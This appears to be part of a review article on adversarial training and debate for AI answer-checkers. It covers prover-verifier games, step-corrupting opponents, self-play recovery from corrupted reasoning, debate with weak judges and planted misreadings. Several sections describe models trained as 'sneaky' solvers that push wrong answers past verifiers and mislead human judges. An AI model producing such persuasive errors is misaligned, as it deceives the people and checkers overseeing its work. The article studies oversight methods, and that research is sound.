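| Checker's response | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Reject every answer with the claim | 2% | 55% | 0.43 |
| Ignore the claim | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The checker gets the most reward by ignoring the claim, so training should push it to do that. The opponent then gains nothing by making the claim and has to produce errors that are themselves hard to detect. Adversarial training could reduce deference in this way because fluent or confident wording no longer predicts that an answer is right, so relying on it doesn't help the checker.

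However, the outcome depends on whether right answers also carry the claim. If none did, the checker would earn 0.88 by rejecting every answer with the claim, more than it would earn by ignoring the claim. It would replace deference with suspicion, much like the verifiers that rejected correct restaurant recommendations accompanied by a detailed account of checking.

The game can also fail if the opponent finds one error that fools the checker and keeps repeating it. The checker learns to catch that error and little else, and it may forget how to catch errors it learned earlier. The game can also fail if the opponent's wrong answers become so convincing that the checker can't tell them from right ones. Every level of strictness then earns the same average reward of zero, so nothing stops the checker from drifting toward rejecting everything.

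This training may miss errors that the opponent does not recognize as errors. An opponent that misunderstands a theorem cannot misuse it on purpose, and if the model that labels its answers shares the misunderstanding, the critic earns a reward for accepting the mistake.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried an early version of this game with large language models. They adapted a design that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The OpenAI team wanted *legible* solutions, meaning ones that people could check easily. The solver and verifier were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, and they worked on school mathematics problems.

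The solver was told to be either helpful or sneaky. It was rewarded for right answers in the helpful role and for wrong answers in the sneaky role, and in both roles the reward was larger when the verifier gave the answer a higher score. Each round, the verifier trained on a balanced mix of answers from earlier rounds' solvers, which makes it harder for a solver that repeats itself to disrupt the training.

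The helpful role also addresses the problem of right answers that lack the claim. Training rewards both right and wrong answers for being convincing, so both should pick up the same persuasive features, which would then not help the verifier tell right answers from wrong ones.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealized version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when two conditions can both hold at once: the helpful solver always gives right answers that the verifier accepts, and no solver can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. The proof allows a solver to be any rule that turns problems into answers, so it guarantees nothing about real models.

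In the experiments, the verifiers became harder to fool, even with kinds of attack they had not trained on. The sneaky solver's errors became subtler. The helpful solver became more accurate but remained less accurate than a solver trained only to get the right answer, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

People who had limited time to judge the solutions became more accurate on the helpful solver's work and less accurate on the sneaky solver's. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) announced that the training made text easier for people to evaluate, which is true of the helpful solutions, but the training also produced a solver that was better at misleading people.

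The verifier learned by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same question, so its scores rank answers but don't set a cut-off for accepting them. How often it accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones therefore depends on where a developer later sets the cut-off.

### Opponents that corrupt single steps

Juneja and colleagues trained a *process reward model*, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. The verifier and its opponent were both copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The opponent took a correct step from the reference solution to a competition problem and rewrote it to contain an error. A program then decided whether the rewritten step was wrong by comparing it with the reference on numbers, nouns, order of operations and overall similarity. The program probably mislabelled some steps, since a valid step can look quite different from the reference.

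Half of the verifier's training steps were correct. The rest came from current and past versions of the opponent, so that the verifier would still catch old errors. Both players also received a bonus for varied output. Without it, the accuracy of a solver guided by the verifier fell by about 4 points.

The opponent's errors became subtler during training. On a problem about rolling a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rules of the game in a way that looked consistent, and eventually it took a plain average of probabilities when it should have taken a weighted one.

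To test the verifier, the researchers had it guide solvers that could sample up to five versions of each step. The table compares the verifier with ReST-MCTS, a verifier trained on fixed data from a search over possible solutions. Each figure is an average calculated from the paper's separate results for four solvers.

| Test | Accuracy with fixed training data | Accuracy with adversarial training | Difference (points) |
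|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3% | 88.5% | −0.8 |
| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% | +5.2 |
| AIME | 83.9% | 86.4% | +2.5 |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% | +1.6 |

The average gain is 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 points in the paper's summary. Adversarial training did not help on MATH500, which comes from the same collection as the training problems. It did help on unfamiliar problems, as would be expected if the verifier had learned general signs of error. The "Hard Neg." baseline, which judging by its name used fixed but difficult errors, scored 3.3 and 5.6 points lower on average with the two solvers tested. That comparison tests more directly whether the errors need to adapt.

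The benefit carried over to solvers much larger than either player. The gain was 1.8 points with Gemma 3 12B, 1.9 with Gemma 3 27B, 2.9 with GPT-OSS-20B and 2.6 with GPT-OSS-120B. Juneja and colleagues also argue that verifiers trained on fixed data can become less useful as solvers grow. Their main evidence is an average of 72.6% for Gemma 3 27B, but the five scores it summarizes average 79.9%, so the apparent decline is probably due to an error in the table.

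On university science problems, the adversarially trained verifier beat the fixed-data one by 1.2 to 1.7 points with every solver. With Gemma 3 12B, however, a prompting method that needed no trained verifier scored 47.6%, compared with 43.2% for the adversarially trained verifier.

Most of these results measure the solver's final accuracy, which shows only indirectly how well the verifier works. On human-labelled steps, the new verifier had the highest precision and recall of the methods compared, so it had not simply become stricter.

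The verifier also worked well as a training reward. Gemma 3 12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 when it trained on this verifier's scores, compared with 83.0% for the fixed-data verifier and 80.0% for a reward based only on the final answer. Its accuracy should not have risen this much if it had mainly learned to exploit the verifier.

The verifier still missed cases where a solver used a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, it accepted a step in which a solver applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the opponent rarely managed to produce this kind of error. Consistent with this, a larger opponent improved results more than a larger verifier did.

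### Recovering from corrupted reasoning

A similar game can train a solver to notice mistakes in text it has already started to build on. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) had one model play both sides. They used only problems the model had solved in all four attempts before training.

1. The model wrote a correct solution, and a program cut it off at the start or after a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length.
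2. In the role of the opponent, the model rewrote roughly the next tenth of the solution so that it contained a misleading step.
3. In the role of the solver, the model continued from the corrupted text. The solver earned 1 if it reached the right answer, and the opponent earned 1 if it did not.

Early in training the solver almost never recovered, which left little to reinforce. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same item, and the solver learns nothing when all of them fail. If 1% of attempts recover, a group of eight attempts contains a recovery only about 8% of the time.

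The researchers therefore added *repair guidance*. They showed the model the original and corrupted passages side by side and had it write a short repair. They then trained it to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone.

The table shows how often each model reached the right answer on school mathematics problems after GPT-5 corrupted its solution. GPT-5 was not the opponent in training, but it wrote the repairs for one of the comparison methods.

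| Model | Before training | Game without guidance | Guidance written by GPT-5 | Guidance written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12% | 34% | 53% | 96% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14% | 37% | 56% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14% | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 44% | 67% | 99% |

With the adversarial game alone, each model recovered in fewer than half of the cases. Most of the improvement came from the guidance, and the model's own repairs worked much better than GPT-5's. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the model's own repairs were already close to what it would naturally write, so training had less to change.

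The models also became better at finding and explaining the first error in solutions they were given. Qwen3-4B's score on one such test rose from 15% to 93%. The test used problems the models could already solve, so their low scores before training evidently came from being swayed by the corrupted passage, not from an inability to do the mathematics. This is strong evidence that training can reduce something close to anchoring.

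These scores are weaker evidence about checking in general, because none of them measures how often a trained model would reject a correct solution. The passages used for recovery training always contained a corruption, so the models may have learned to expect one. Accuracy on ordinary problems rose (from 77% to 83% for Qwen3-4B), but solving a problem is different from judging whether a given answer is right.

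The trained models were much worse at correcting their own mistakes than planted errors. When Li and colleagues showed them their own wrong answers and asked for a revision, the models corrected only 6% to 11%, up from 0% to 4% before training. The planted errors were in problems that the model could solve, but its own mistakes were often in problems that it could not, and practice in resisting misleading text does little about errors that the model would make anyway.

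### A critic that can argue against the answer

A critic can also help a judge without any adversarial training. In *debate*, models argue in front of a judge, and the judge decides which one is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether this helps a weaker judge grade a stronger solver's answers.

In the baseline, called *consultancy*, the solver gave an answer and argued for it, and the judge decided whether it was right. In debate, another copy of the solver's model acted as critic. It chose whether to agree with the answer and argued for its view. The researchers did not force the critic to object, so it had no reason to invent a fault in an answer it judged correct.

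The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with automatic checks. The table shows the change in *macro-F1*, the average of the judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers.

| Task | Solver and critic (own solve rate) | Judge (own solve rate) | Change from adding the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
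| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

For the three pairs that benefited, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points while its false rejection rate stayed about the same. The critic therefore helped these judges tell right answers from wrong ones instead of just making them stricter. The changes for the other two pairs could be due to chance, although a benefit of 3 to 5 points might have gone undetected.

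Elasky and colleagues found that the pairs that benefited from debate differed from the others in two ways. The critic was clearly better at classifying the answers than the unaided judge, and the judge checked the critic's argument instead of merely repeating it. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judges in the successful pairs had done their own verification in 91% to 100% of debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate.

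That drop looks like deference to the critic. It did not reduce gpt-oss-20B's accuracy because the critic was about as accurate as the judge, but deferring to a less accurate critic could have. The experiment cannot show which of the two differences matters more, because it includes only five pairs and the differences appear together.

Critics can also correct a judge that is too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject right answers when it saw only the answer. Showing it the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong ones by about 9. Qwen3.5-35B tended to accept wrong answers, and the critic's opening statement cut its acceptance of them by 35 points while slightly raising its acceptance of right ones.

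The benefit was smaller with a stronger judge. When Qwen3.5-122B also acted as judge, it scored 81% in consultancy, compared with 69% for the smaller judge. The score in debate stayed at about 84%, so the benefit shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The judge's prompt also affected the results. Removing the instructions to distrust the solver and to work through an independent check improved the smaller Qwen judge's score in consultancy and halved the benefit of debate to 7.3 points. The same change made gpt-oss-20B a worse judge.

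Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. For the larger Qwen pair, adding a second solver to argue for its own answer did not reliably help. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a single independent critique, provided the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims.

A solver can also defer to a bad critic. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trained solvers to keep right answers when a critic invents a flaw and to fix wrong ones when a critic finds a real flaw, without knowing which kind of critic they face. After two rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.4% to 51.7%.

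### Misreadings that a training loop cannot remove

Debate needs a critic that can detect the error, and an adversarial loop needs an opponent that can produce it. Chauhan and colleagues tested what a training loop can remove by planting two misreadings in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which read "at most n" as "less than n" and counted from zero when asked for the k-th smallest item in a list. Their loop rewarded no opponent for deception, but it shared some requirements with an adversarial loop.

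In each round, the model wrote tasks, an answer key supplied the solutions, and the model attempted each task eight times. It then trained on its correct attempts at tasks it had solved between one and seven times. This training can therefore directly remove a misreading only if a task exposes it, the key contradicts it, and at least one attempt happens to be right.

The "at most" misreading shows how much the key matters. When the key came from the model's own code, the model gave the true answer in no more than 3% of attempts after training. When the key came from the model as it was before the planting, that share rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. The second result is close to a best case, because the researchers chose a source they knew did not share the error.

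Training with a good key barely reduced the counting error, which affected at least 99% of the model's attempts. In the first round of one run, the key was right on 395 of the 428 such tasks that the researchers could check, but only one task passed the filter for training, because the model almost never gave a right answer to reinforce. After six rounds, the error rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%. A checker that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer would pose the same problem, because reinforcement learning can reward a rejection only if the checker makes one.

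In some cases a new error replaced the old one. In the longest run, the model learned to count items equal to the limit and was right in 88% of attempts on lists that contained one. On lists without one, which the old misreading had not affected, it counted too many items in 46% of attempts, up from 7%. In one case it listed 17 among the prices that were "at most 16".

Nearly every task the model had written included the limit in the list, so its training contained few examples of where the correction should stop. When the researchers asked it for lists without the limit, all 2,061 tasks they could check still included it. The planting was partly responsible, since the original model left the limit out in 27% of such tasks. But the result shows how an opponent's habits can restrict what a checker learns. A checker that sees confident wording only on wrong answers could likewise learn to reject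 confident answers even when they are right.

### How to tell whether deference has fallen

The earlier test for trained critics, which compares verdicts on the same wrong answers with and without a claim of checking, also works for confident and plain wording, provided the reasoning stays the same:

deference gap = false acceptance rate (confident) − false acceptance rate (plain)

The comparison before and after training must use the same false rejection rate. Suppose that a checker's sensitivity (d′) is 1.5 for plain wrong answers and 1.0 for confident ones, because confident wording makes an error look less wrong. Under the bell-curve model, if the checker rejects 10% of right answers, it accepts 41% of the plain wrong answers and 61% of the confident ones, a gap of 20 points. If it becomes strict enough to reject half of the right answers, those figures fall to 7% and 16%. The gap shrinks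 to 9 points, although confident wording still lowers the checker's sensitivity by the same amount.

Correct answers should also appear in both wordings. Otherwise, a checker that had learned to reject anything confident would appear to have overcome its deference. The answers should come from solvers that were not used in training, because a checker may learn to recognize one opponent's style.

None of these studies makes that comparison in its main results, although some meet part of the standard. Li and colleagues tested their models against an opponent not used in training, but they measured recovery and error-finding, not false rejection. Elasky and colleagues reduced false acceptance at a roughly constant false rejection rate, but they trained no models and did not vary how confident the answers sounded. Kirchner and colleagues' design comes closest because their opponent could use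 any wording that raised the verifier's score. But their main measure, the verifier's resistance to sneaky solutions, doesn't separate the effect of a persuasive presentation from that of a subtle mistake.
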